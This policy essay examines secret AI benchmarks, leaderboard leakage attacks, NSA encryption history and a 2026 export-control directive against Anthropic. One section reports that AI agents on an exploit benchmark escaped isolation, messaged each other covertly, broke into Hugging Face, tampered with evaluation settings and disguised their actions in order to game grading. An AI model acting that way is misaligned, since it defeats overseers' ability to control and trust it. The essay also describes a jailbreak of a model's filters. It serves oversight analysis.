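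Secrecy also doesn't keep problems hard. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. That score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI's access can hardly explain it, because if Tier 4 includes any problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked, the model missed at most one of them. Access matters much more for mid-range scores, where knowing a few answers could move a model ahead of its rivals or across a threshold.

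People who rely on a secret test therefore need published rules on who may see it. Before publishing the first score, the tester should disclose who paid for the items, who owns them, which people or companies have seen the questions or answers, and whether they have agreed in writing not to train models on them. The tester can disclose all of this without revealing any items.

Classification helps with part of the problem by limiting who may see the tasks. But the public doesn't know whether AI companies or their contractors helped write the cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409. If one developer's cleared staff helped write it, its rivals would be at the same disadvantage as OpenAI's rivals were on FrontierMath, and they might never find out.

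### NIST's platform: secret data and a public method

The government already has a testing program that withholds data and publishes most of the rest. NIST (2026) set out the plan for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) platform on July 24. Outside organizations give NIST unpublished data and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST, as a neutral third party, tests them in a closed environment. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* schedules testing to begin in August.

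The platform started with three tests, none of them about hacking. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the number of trials and the scoring measure for each:

- judging the state of quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons, from 641 images
- checking whether software has correctly identified genetic variants, in 10,000 trials
- recognizing public emergencies in video frames, in 3,000 trials.

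Each test has a public plan. The one for quantum dots, also from NIST (2026), states when the images were made, how an algorithm labeled them, how four experts checked the labels, and what the model must return. It leaves out the images, their labels and the exact wording of the prompt. For each image, the model gives the probabilities of no dot, a single dot and a double dot. The score is the average squared difference between those probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better.

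An outsider can learn a surprising amount from that formula. NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one model in August, under the name "Example Model 1", with a quantum dot score of 0.27 and a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 0.30. Imagine a program that ignores the images and always answers "one third" for each possibility. When the correct answer is certain, its score is

((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) / 3 = 2/9, or about 0.22

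and when the correct answer is less certain, its score is even lower. The example model therefore did worse than a program that never looks at the images. On the genetics test its average error rate was 56 percent, which is worse than tossing a coin. Nobody needs to see the secret data to work this out, but without the formula the figure of 0.27 would mean very little.

NIST plans a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with their uncertainty. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect the data and the submitted models as "controlled unclassified information", which the government restricts but does not classify.

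AITE is a limited precedent for a cyber benchmark. Its first tasks aren't dangerous, no rule depends on the scores, and companies can choose not to take part if they fear a bad result under their own name. But like CAISI's reports, it shows that a federal agency can describe a test in detail and still keep the data secret.

### How feedback leaks the answers

Even if nobody outside sees the items, scores reveal information about them. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and a participant can submit answers as often as they like. They submit a list of guesses and note the score. Then they change the first answer and submit again. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. They can repeat this for each question and find every answer in at most 101 submissions, without knowing anything about the subject.

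An organizer can make this harder by rounding the scores. But Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that still works with fairly coarse scores:

1. Submit many random lists of answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50 percent.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list of random answers does slightly better than chance on average, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 100 random lists for 100 questions, the final list would get about 70 answers right. It would still get only about half of any new questions right, so the extra 20 points come entirely from leaked information.

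Blum and Hardt prove that this false gain can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of questions. Until the score nears its maximum, four times as many submissions roughly double the gain, and four times as many questions roughly halve it. They tried the attack on 4,000 hidden answers, using the scoring method of Kaggle, a machine learning competition website. The error in the public score grew rapidly with the number of submissions.

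The attack uses only whether each list reached 50 percent, so it works with "pass" or "fail" results instead of exact scores.

The Ladder method reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A score can rise by that margin only a limited number of times, so the participant can't learn much about the test set. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 raises the upper limit on the Ladder's error by a factor of about 1.4, while the error under ordinary scoring can grow tenfold.

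In practice the leak may be smaller than the theory allows. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ranking hardly changed, because the participants had overfitted very little. The Ladder is weaker against someone with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts require about ten times as many items.

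A developer can't attack a cyber benchmark in quite this way, because it submits a model that has to do the tasks, not a list of answers. But it can still gain from repeated testing. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent on 100 tasks and a model's true success rate is 55 percent. The model should be covered, but it has about a 13 percent chance of scoring below 50. If the developer submits five slightly different versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one scores below 50 is about 51 percent. The developer could then release that version.

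Repeated answers can also reveal a secret threshold. A developer with a similar test could submit a series of weaker and stronger versions and see which ones the government covers. If each answer halves the possible range, seven answers are enough to find the threshold to within one point. Real results would be noisier, and the two tests wouldn't match exactly, but the developer would still learn roughly where the threshold is.

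Executive Order 14409 sets no limit on how often a developer may ask for a decision, though the unpublished framework might. Officials could treat closely related versions as one model and keep a fresh set of tasks for the final decision. They could also adapt the Ladder's rule by releasing a model from coverage only if its new score is clearly lower than its previous one. These measures would give less information to a developer that honestly wants to understand a result.

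### Models as a source of leaks

In July 2026 the leak came from the models being tested, several of which OpenAI was running on the exploit benchmark ExploitGym with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, exchanged messages through an internal software server, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed in the messages were among those 198.

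OpenAI's first account of the motive differed from later ones. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. In August, an outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. The investigators counted about 1,200 agents in the message exchange and about 700 in the attack.

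By then the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read in the benchmark's published paper that scoring also checked whether a model had used the intended flaw, so they broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool that check. OpenAI's own version of the scoring software didn't include the check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

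The August explanation has better support, because Wijk and colleagues read the agents' messages and reasoning. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could redact their report. Both accounts could also be true, since agents may have taken solutions while looking for information about the scoring.

Some of the agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also exposed test material to other people by copying private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset there. In a separate break-in on July 19, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Shepparton News reported that the activity that day targeted automated systems that evaluate the models, but ultimately did not affect the records those systems reviewed.

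More openness about the scoring might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have produced valid scores. If the agents had known that OpenAI didn't check their methods, they could have cheated quietly and received full marks. The benchmark's public code also made it easy to work out the answers. Designers can publish the rule that a model must exploit the intended flaw and keep the code that generates the answers private.

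A classified cyber benchmark carries the same risk, because a model that is good at breaking into computers could use that skill on the one running the test. Testers need to keep the answers and the grading software on machines the model can't reach, and give the model a way to abandon a task that may be impossible. They also can't fully trust the record of what a model did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined.

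### What has to stay secret

For a score to stay valid, only the items and their answers have to be secret, and only for a limited time. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k once three unrelated open models reached 95 percent, or in June 2025 at the latest. The government could similarly promise to publish retired tasks, except those containing attacks that still work. It should also have spare tasks. To test closed models, Zhang and colleagues had to send their problems to the developers' servers, so they kept a few back in case the rest leaked.

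Testers can publish their method, apart from anything that would let a model work out the answers. A developer that knows the tools, budget and number of attempts can prepare its model for them. This may raise the score, but it is closer to good elicitation than to cheating, and testers who want to measure a model's best performance should welcome it.

Publishing the threshold wouldn't help a model solve any task. It could let a developer keep a model's score just below the threshold, but a developer that gets several test results can estimate a hidden threshold too. Officials would therefore need to check for deliberate failure whether or not they published the threshold.

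Detailed results reveal more about a private test set than a single score does. The answer to a yes-or-no question contains one bit of information, so a full list of answers to 100 such questions contains 100 bits, while a single score out of 100 contains fewer than seven. A tester can therefore publish one final score for each released model at little risk, but should hold back task-by-task results until it retires the tasks.

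A private test set can protect validity in all these ways without being classified, as long as its owner controls who sees it. A task might be classified because it contains a working attack, for example, but such reasons seldom apply to the number of attempts or the scoring rule.

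## US encryption standards: earlier technical choices the NSA kept secret

The NSA, whose director now decides which AI models are covered, has asked the public to trust its secret technical judgment before. Between the 1970s and the 2000s, it helped shape three US encryption schemes and kept part of its reasoning secret each time. Outsiders eventually learned enough to judge all three. The secret work was sound in two cases, and the agency had almost certainly arranged a back door in the third.

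### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 and 1974 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) invited proposals for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. The NSA didn't submit one. "We felt there wouldn't be a lot of trust," an NSA official recalled in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). The Bureau chose IBM's entry, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

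DES encrypts a message 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the 64 bits with part of a secret 56-bit key, then passes the result through eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, which replace each group of six bits with four bits. The tables are the only part of DES that simple algebra can't undo, so the cipher's security depends on their entries. A designer who understood such tables better than anyone else could, in principle, choose entries that looked arbitrary but contained a weakness only the designer knew.

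IBM published the tables but not its criteria for choosing them. Experts at a government workshop in September 1977 judged the cipher sound but complained that they couldn't fully assess it without the criteria, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978). IBM replied that the NSA had asked it not to discuss sensitive information found in the agency's testing. Critics alleged that the NSA had tampered with the tables to create a trapdoor.

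They also objected to the key's length, which was public. An attacker can always try every key, and each extra bit doubles the work. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. At an earlier workshop, in 1976, most participants thought a special machine costing $10 million to $12 million could try them all in six months to ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

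### The Senate committee's summary

The committee investigated the allegations in a classified study. Its staff interviewed people at the NSA, IBM and elsewhere and read more than 200 pages of documents. The four-page public summary confirmed that the NSA had influenced both disputed choices. The agency had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had "indirectly assisted" with the tables. But the committee found that the NSA had not tampered with the design and that IBM had made all the relevant decisions.

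The summary provided a limited check on the NSA's secret choices. It officially documented the NSA's role, and it came from an outside committee that oversees the agency. But it gave conclusions without the evidence, so anyone who distrusted the NSA had to trust the committee instead. It didn't reveal the criteria or explain why the NSA had wanted a shorter key, though an agency that reads other people's messages has an obvious interest in keys it might one day be able to break.

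The committee also acknowledged that it couldn't settle the scientific argument about the key. It reported that most scientists it consulted thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years, and it urged the Bureau to keep watching how computers developed.

A congressional committee could publish a similar summary about the AI benchmark without revealing any of its tasks. It could state, for example, who chose the threshold and whether anyone changed it after seeing a model's score.

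### What the secret criteria were for

The suspicion about the tables lasted until the 1990s. Starting in 1988, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir developed an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at how the results differ. The unknown key affects both messages in a pair alike, so it cancels out when the attacker compares the two inputs to a table. For a given input difference, some output differences are more likely than others, and with enough pairs the attacker can work out the key.

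DES resisted this attack surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, who had helped design its tables at IBM, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The IBM team had known of the method by 1974 and chose the table entries to defeat it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the method, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

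One of the criteria shows how the protection works. For any given difference between two inputs, a table has 32 possible pairs of inputs, and no more than eight of them may produce the same difference in the output. Each table that a difference passes through therefore leaves the attacker with at most a one-in-four chance of predicting the result. The best pattern for an attacker goes through three neighboring tables in every second round, and succeeds each time with probability

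7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 0.4 percent

The attack's two-round pattern has to succeed six times over 12 rounds, which happens about once in 160 trillion attempts. That matches Biham and Shamir's estimate of how many messages the target machine would have to encrypt.

Coppersmith acknowledged that he was not neutral. But the tables had been public since the mid-1970s, so anyone could check them against his list, and a group of outside researchers had already worked out several of the criteria in 1976. His account is less helpful on how much the NSA contributed. He credits IBM's team with the tables and mentions only "technical advice" from the agency.

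Secrecy may also have hidden a gap in the design criteria. Mitsuru Matsui had recently found another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needed less text than Biham and Shamir's. Coppersmith described a stricter criterion that would have made the cipher more resistant to this attack, but as far as he could remember, the team hadn't used it. Outsiders might have suggested it if they had seen the list of criteria in the 1970s.

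Coppersmith concluded that neither attack was as practical as trying every key. The short key was therefore the weakest part of DES. Its length had always been public, although the NSA's role in reducing it was only alleged until the Senate committee confirmed it. Azizi Search's *Data Encryption Standard*, an encyclopedia article, describes 56 bits as too short for modern use. The critics were wrong about the secret choice, but they could assess the key length with arithmetic and were right about it.

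### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed a new encryption chip, called Clipper, for telephones and other devices. The chip used Skipjack, a classified cipher designed by the NSA. Clipper also had a back door, which the government announced openly. At the start of each conversation the chip sent a block of data containing that conversation's key, encrypted with a key unique to the chip. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two government agencies each held half of the chip's key and would hand over their halves for an authorized wiretap.

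To answer fears of a second, hidden back door in Skipjack, NIST invited 11 outside experts to examine it. They would need security clearances and could publish their conclusions but not the cipher's workings. *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993) reports that six declined. The five who accepted were only partly independent. Ernest Brickell worked at Sandia, a national laboratory, and David Maher at AT&T, which was about to sell Clipper telephones to the government. Walter Tuchman had been on the IBM team that designed DES.

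Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) describe their review of the Skipjack cipher in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*. The panel first met on June 21 and finished the report on July 28. Skipjack's designer explained every feature of the cipher, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described the team's attempts to break it. The panel then ran its own tests, which NSA staff helped program, and found no patterns in the output, no unusually weak keys and no openings to differential cryptanalysis.

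The panel concluded that there was "no significant risk" of a shortcut attack and calculated that trying every key would be out of reach for decades. Skipjack's key had 80 bits, 24 more than that of DES. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 36 years (24 × 1.5) before breaking Skipjack cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993. In the panel's most speculative example, a $1.2 billion machine took a year to try every Skipjack key, a speed at which it would try every DES key in about two seconds.

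Dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break Skipjack, many for at least a year, and the panel acknowledged in its report that it had no time for anything comparable. It concentrated on reviewing the NSA's own design and evaluation process, so its verdict depended heavily on what the agency told it. One member, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, later testified that Skipjack contained no trapdoor, a stronger claim than the joint report's "no significant risk".

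Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a rival encryption system, had a different objection. He told Gomes that the panel would see only part of Clipper, and that there were many other places to tamper with it. The panel recognized that security depended on the whole system, but parts of it were still being designed, so the panel assessed only the cipher and put off the rest.

The flaw turned up in the part that the panel had put off. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, had no access to the classified design, but the NSA lent him a computer card with a related chip on it and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how he got around the escrow. The 128-bit block of data for wiretappers contained a 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit encrypted key and a 16-bit checksum, a short code for detecting errors. A receiving chip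 would not decrypt anything without a valid block, but it didn't have the sender's chip key, so it could check only the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has just 65,536 possible values, so someone could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, and then use Skipjack at full strength while sending the government a useless key.

The flaw let two people have a conversation that the police couldn't decode, which defeated the purpose of Clipper. It didn't let a third party decode anyone's conversation, as The New York Times (1994) reported. Blaze thinks cost and distrust would have made the scheme fail anyway.

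The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998 because, according to the Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998), companies needed the cipher to build cheaper compatible products. Outside researchers immediately started looking for weaknesses. In *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) showed how to break a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds slightly faster than by trying every key. They found a difference that can never occur and ruled out every key that would produce it. They also found that removing three of the cipher's 320 exclusive-or operations, a basic way of combining bits, let them break it in seconds on a personal computer.

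The full cipher survived, so the panel's main conclusion held up, but its report did not show how small the security margin was. Review by cleared experts can answer a narrow question fairly well. A similar review could work for an AI benchmark if the reviewers had more than five weeks and could examine the threshold as well as the tasks.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers make them with a generator that turns a little true randomness into a long series of numbers. In June 2006 NIST approved four such generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was very slow, and researchers had already shown that its output wasn't quite random.

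The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible. The generator's state is a secret number *s*. It outputs the first coordinate of *sQ* with the top 16 bits removed, and the first coordinate of *sP* becomes the next state.

Some number *d* always exists for which *P* = *dQ*. Calculating it from the published points is infeasible, but whoever made *Q* by multiplying *P* by a secret number can find it easily. Anyone who knows *d* can break the generator:

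1. Take one output and guess the 16 missing bits, which gives at most 65,536 candidates for *sQ*.
2. Multiply each candidate by *d*. For the right one, *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.
3. Read off the first coordinate of *sP*, which is the next state, and calculate every later number.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented this attack at a conference in August 2007. They tested it by replacing *Q* with a point they had made themselves, and 32 bytes of output were always enough to identify the state. But they were careful not to accuse anyone in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual*. The standard didn't explain where *Q* came from, so they couldn't know whether its designer had *d*.

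NIST had known for years that there was a question about *Q*. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs the history from emails and drafts that later became public. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the standard's two NIST authors, asked an outside colleague where *Q* came from. The colleague replied that it was in effect made from a random private key. He added that the designers could have generated it in a way that made *d* much harder to know, but that the NSA had blocked the idea and he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly. In one draft Kelsey admitted that the mathematics was beyond his competence and asked for help from "one of the NSA guys".

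Ferguson raised the attack with a standards committee in 2005. As Kelsey later recalled, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST then added instructions for users who wanted to generate their own points, but advised against doing so and refused to certify products that did. None of the documents published at the time named the NSA as the designer.

NIST kept the generator in the standard after the 2007 talk because it had "no evidence" that anyone had the secret numbers. No outsider could have supplied that evidence, since only the people who chose *Q* could know whether anyone did. NIST changed its position only after September 2013, when newspapers reported on classified NSA memos, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST immediately advised against using the generator,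 and in April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft of its revised standard, citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm" (NIST, 2014).

By then the generator was in dozens of products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make it the default in one of them. Bernstein and his co-workers put their own *Q* into that product and recovered the generator's state from an ordinary secure web connection in under three seconds.

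Nobody outside the NSA has found *d* for the original points, so the back door has not been strictly proven. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and was happy for others to choose different points. Bernstein and colleagues note that the NSA has never explained the rule against certifying other points, or why it stopped discussion of a safer *Q*.

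An outside review in July 2014 blamed "procedural weaknesses" at NIST, which must by law consult the NSA on its standards. According to Help Net Security's *NIST releases report on cryptography expertise*, the reviewers wanted NIST to be able to assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted". Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA decides, with advice from NIST.

### What outsiders had to work with

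The NSA gave assurances in all three cases, so they didn't help outsiders distinguish one case from another. It certified that it knew of no weakness in DES, its chief evaluator was confident that nobody could break Skipjack except by trying every key, and it described the points in Dual_EC_DRBG as securely generated. On this record, outsiders have no good reason to assume that a secret AI threshold is rigged or to take the agency's word that it isn't.

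Having something to attack helped outside researchers. The government published DES in full, Blaze had a card he could plug into his computer, and NIST's standard was free to download. The only secret in Dual_EC_DRBG was where one point came from, and Shumow and Ferguson could still show what knowing it would allow. With a classified benchmark, outsiders have no tasks, scoring rule or threshold to examine. They can run their own tests on a model once it is public, but if their results seem to conflict with a designation, they can't tell whether the NSA made a mistake or measured something else.

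A cipher is also easier to judge than a threshold. If someone finds a way to break a cipher faster than its designers claimed was possible, any competent mathematician can confirm it. A threshold reflects a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, so even someone who could see it might be unable to prove it wrong.

Outsiders also had plenty of time. DES was still in use when Coppersmith published the criteria, 17 years after it became a standard, so the answer still mattered. An answer about the AI benchmark that took 17 years would come far too late to be useful.

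## The June 2026 directive to Anthropic: a decision without published criteria

On June 12, 2026, seven weeks before the government's classified benchmark and the framework were due, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down worldwide that night. Commerce acted under export-control law, not Executive Order 14409, which gives the department only an advisory role and states that it does not provide for licensing.

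### The deadline and the directive

Anthropic had released the models on June 9. Fable, the version with filters against dangerous cyber work, went to the general public, and Mythos went to a small number of organizations that use it for defense. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government hadn't objected.

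Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable's filters. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on June 11 in a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

Accounts of the next morning conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government's warning came without any earlier communication. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details beyond a "national security threat". Herrera and Nolan also report a 90-minute deadline,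 but the official's account in Axios doesn't mention one.

The 90-minute deadline came from that phone call, not the written directive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline passed, and took effect immediately. Users lost access at about 10 p.m. Later accounts often merge the two demands. For example, Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a nonprofit's lawsuit seeking records of the government's AI reviews, describes the directive as leading to a worldwide suspension within 90 minutes.

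### What the letter required and what Anthropic chose

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it. Under export rules, a foreign person can be someone living in the United States who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, so the letter covered some of Anthropic's staff. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

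The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company decided to do so because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. For Fable, it is hard to see what else the company could have done that evening. For Mythos, it knew which organizations had access, but they probably employed foreign nationals too. When Lutnick restored Mythos to some of them two weeks later, he had to explicitly exempt their foreign employees as a category.

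| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License required for every foreign person | License required for every foreign person |
| June 26 | No license required for listed organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own | No change |
| June 30 | No license required | No license required |

In the June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By September, according to Protect Democracy, the government had published neither the list nor the criteria for getting on it. Commerce was choosing "trusted partners" more than a month before the framework meant to govern their selection existed.

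Anthropic restored Fable on July 1 with a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement has made Fable less convenient for customers.

### Whether access is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, without public rulemaking, that it needs a license for a particular export. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

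The second power fits poorly with a rule that also covered Canadians and Japanese. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

A more basic doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question and reads the answer. The user never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that using software remotely is not an export if the underlying technology is not transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

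Commerce could argue that a foreign company could put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the replies, which would transfer some of the technology. It could also argue that an individual answer, such as working attack code, could itself be controlled technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal framework plausible but argues that a ban on all foreign access depends on whether Anthropic's filters worked. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court probably has little left to decide.

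The directive also went through less internal review than the order requires for a designation, which the NSA director must discuss with several other officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

### The evidence

The government cited no benchmark score. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that night, that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

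Anthropic also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. In the report, Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

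Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, also thought the government's response was out of line with the report, since the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, considered the jailbreak far more serious and said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The obvious way to settle that disagreement is to run the technique on several models. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers give Sacks little support, but this account of their findings comes from the company they were testing. Earlier that month, officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports.

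The jailbreak also can't explain the whole directive. It bypassed Fable's filters, but Lutnick also restricted Mythos, which had fewer filters to bypass. Worry about who was using Mythos explains that restriction better. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Anthropic's Mythos models and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. This account also fits the letter's stated concern about foreign military intelligence, though it depends on unnamed sources.

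An official who spoke to Axios came closest to giving a public threshold. The official said other models weren't a threat because they didn't pass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. That bar means little without a specific test, since GPT-5.5 could score higher than the earlier Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles and much lower on writing exploits. Even a good capability benchmark would not have addressed the immediate dispute, which was about how easily people could get around Fable's filters.

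### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 two weeks later. The government's request for a limited release is well established because OpenAI itself announced it. Which offices made the request is less well documented. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said it came from ONCD and the White House science office.

The extent of the government's control over the list of customers is less certain. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved about 20 companies. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer. If that report is accurate, the government had a veto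 that OpenAI's public statement didn't mention.

There is little evidence of a formal agreement. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI negotiated one, but only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes without direct knowledge. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its participation as voluntary but objected to such a process as a long-term default. The limited preview ended on July 9, when OpenAI released the model broadly (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

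### What a developer can demand

A company keeps its constitutional rights when the government invokes national security. The main precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. After a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, President Obama ordered the company to sell them. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Ralls should first have received notice of the action, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to reply, but that Ralls had no right to see the classified evidence.

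The same court applied those requirements in August 2026 to Hesai, which the Defense Department had put on a list of Chinese military companies. If the government shows a specific need for urgency, it can act first and hear the company afterwards, but a general appeal to national security is not enough. For example, a suspected terrorist group could move its money if warned that the government was about to freeze it.

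On June 12 the government had a fairly good case for acting quickly, because Fable was already public and a jailbreak can spread quickly. Urgency justifies delaying a company's hearing, but it doesn't justify refusing one. Anthropic argued its case in meetings over the next two weeks, and a court might have accepted those meetings as a sufficient hearing. The company would also have had to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects. Export decisions are harder than most to challenge on other grounds, because the 2018 Export Control Reform Act largely exempts them from the statute that companies normally use to sue federal agencies.

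The same rights would do little to help a developer challenge a designation under Executive Order 14409. If the tasks, scoring rule, threshold and score are all classified, the government may have almost no unclassified evidence to hand over. A court might also find that a designation takes nothing away from the developer, since the order doesn't require the developer to do anything afterwards. The developer would have a stronger case if officials used the designation to justify an export control or to exclude the company from federal contracts.

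### The supply-chain ruling

Anthropic has won a case of that kind against the Defense Department. The dispute began when the department demanded access to Claude for "all lawful uses" and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

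On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that these actions were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She also found that the government had denied Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, broken the supply-chain statute and acted arbitrarily. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and the department remains free to choose another supplier.

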